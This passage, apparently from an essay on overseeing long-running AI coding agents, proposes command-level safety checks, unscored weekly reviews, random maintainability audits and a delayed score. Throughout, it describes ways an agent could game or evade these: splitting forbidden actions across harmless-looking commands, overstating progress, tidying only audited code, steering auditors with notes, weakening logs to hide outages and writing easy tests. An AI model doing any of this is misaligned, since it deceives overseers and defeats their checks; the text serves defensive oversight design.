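| Agent cannot distort the final measurement | Train on final results, which can also reward good plans that surprise the overseer | Train on final results |
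| Agent can distort the final measurement | Train on the overseer's approval | Limit what the agent can do, and do not rely on either reward |

Shopping advice from a chatbot belongs in the top right. A customer may not be able to check a claim about a television before buying it, but the chatbot cannot change the television that arrives. A coding agent that writes its own tests belongs in the bottom row. Storing the tests and logs where the agent cannot change them would put it in the top row.

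### A six-month schedule for a coding agent

Suppose an agent has to maintain a software system and add features to it for six months. It can keep patching the existing code, or it can first restructure the code so that later features are easier to add.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features added by patching | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Features added with restructuring | 4 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
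| Restructuring's lead in the running total | −6 | −9 | −8 | −4 | +2 | +9 |

Restructuring looks worse at the first four reviews if the principal scores the running total every month. But if another maintainer takes over and continues at the month-6 pace for three more months, restructuring's lead grows from 9 features to 30. The principal therefore wants to score the work late, but cannot leave the agent unwatched until then.

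The following schedule separates safety checks, advice and scoring.

| Part | Timing | What depends on it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check | Before every command | Whether the command runs and the job continues | Anthropic uses a similar check in its tests; wider use is an inference |
| Interim review | Every week | No score, but the agent receives advice | Theory and experiments with people; inference for AI agents |
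| Maintainability audit | Random weeks from week 7 | Part of the late score | Theory supports random timing; the audit itself is an inference |
| Late score | Three months after the job ends | Whether the principal uses the agent again | Theory and studies of executives; inference for AI agents on long jobs |

#### Safety checks

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a program that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The coding agent would need checks that also cover deleting data, changing access permissions and contacting outsiders. A check that looked only for escapes might have missed the police tip, because using web pages was part of the model's task.

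False alarms should pause the job instead of ending it. If a false alarm ended the job in 1% of weeks, the agent would have only a 77% chance of reaching the end of week 26. This would make late results worth less to the agent, just as the risk of dismissal does.

An agent could get past the check by splitting a forbidden action into several commands that each look harmless. Penalizing alarms in training could make this more likely, because the agent may learn to avoid detection rather than the action. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves resistant bacteria alive. The principal should therefore keep alarms out of the training reward and have people search some of the unflagged work for missed problems.

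#### Weekly reviews

At the weekly review, a person reads the agent's plan, looks at the latest results and corrects misunderstandings, but gives no score. Manso's model and the lemonade-stand experiment both support combining prompt feedback with tolerance for early failure. The results from the repair workers in Spain call for caution, so the reviewer should comment on specific problems without giving the agent a weekly number to aim for.

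The agent could game the review by claiming that the restructuring is nearly finished or by persuading the reviewer to relax the requirements. The reviewer can check at least one claim against the code each week, and a different person can decide on changes to the requirements. Whoever calculates the late score should not see the weekly notes, or a good impression in month 2 could affect the result in month 9.

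The principal may also lose patience in month 2, when restructuring is 9 features behind patching. It helps to agree in advance on when the restructuring can be cancelled. In this example, restructuring adds more features per month than patching from month 3 on, so the principal could promise not to cancel it for slow progress before the end of month 4. The agent could try to look faster by splitting one feature into several small ones, so someone other than the agent should decide what counts as a feature.

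#### Maintainability audits

For each audit, a fresh agent adds an unannounced feature to a copy of the code, as in the proposed experiment on review intervals. The audit measures how much work this takes and what breaks.

There are no audits in the first six weeks, when restructuring may leave the code half finished. After that, each week has a 15% chance of an audit, which gives an average of three audits over the remaining 20 weeks and a 4% chance of none. Because the chance is the same every week, the agent gains little by tidying up for a particular date. It should not see the audit results until the job is over.

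The agent could still tidy only the parts of the code that auditors usually change. It could also leave notes that steer the fresh agent toward a quick fix that passes the audit. The principal can make this harder by drawing the features from real user requests and using a different model for each audit. But honest notes are part of good maintenance, so the principal should not simply delete all notes.

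#### The late score

The principal calculates the late score three months after the agent hands over the system. The score is based on the features delivered, the outages users experienced, the audit results and how much work the next maintainer needed to make changes. The reason for the delay is the same as for releasing an executive's pay after retirement.

A late score also gives the agent a reason to distort the evidence over many months. It could weaken the logging in month 1 so that the logs omit an outage in month 5, or write easy tests early and rely on them later. The principal should keep the logs and the scoring tests where the agent cannot change them.

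If that is impossible, the principal should not use the late score as a training reward. An overseer could instead approve or reject each change to the code according to its expected usefulness, as in MONA. The principal could then use the late scores to check whether the overseer's forecasts tend to be right. However, if the overseer starts approving whatever has led to high scores, the agent can again gain by distorting the scores.

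The agent could also leave faults that appear only after month 9. Scoring the work later would catch more of them, but the next maintainer's decisions would then affect the score more.
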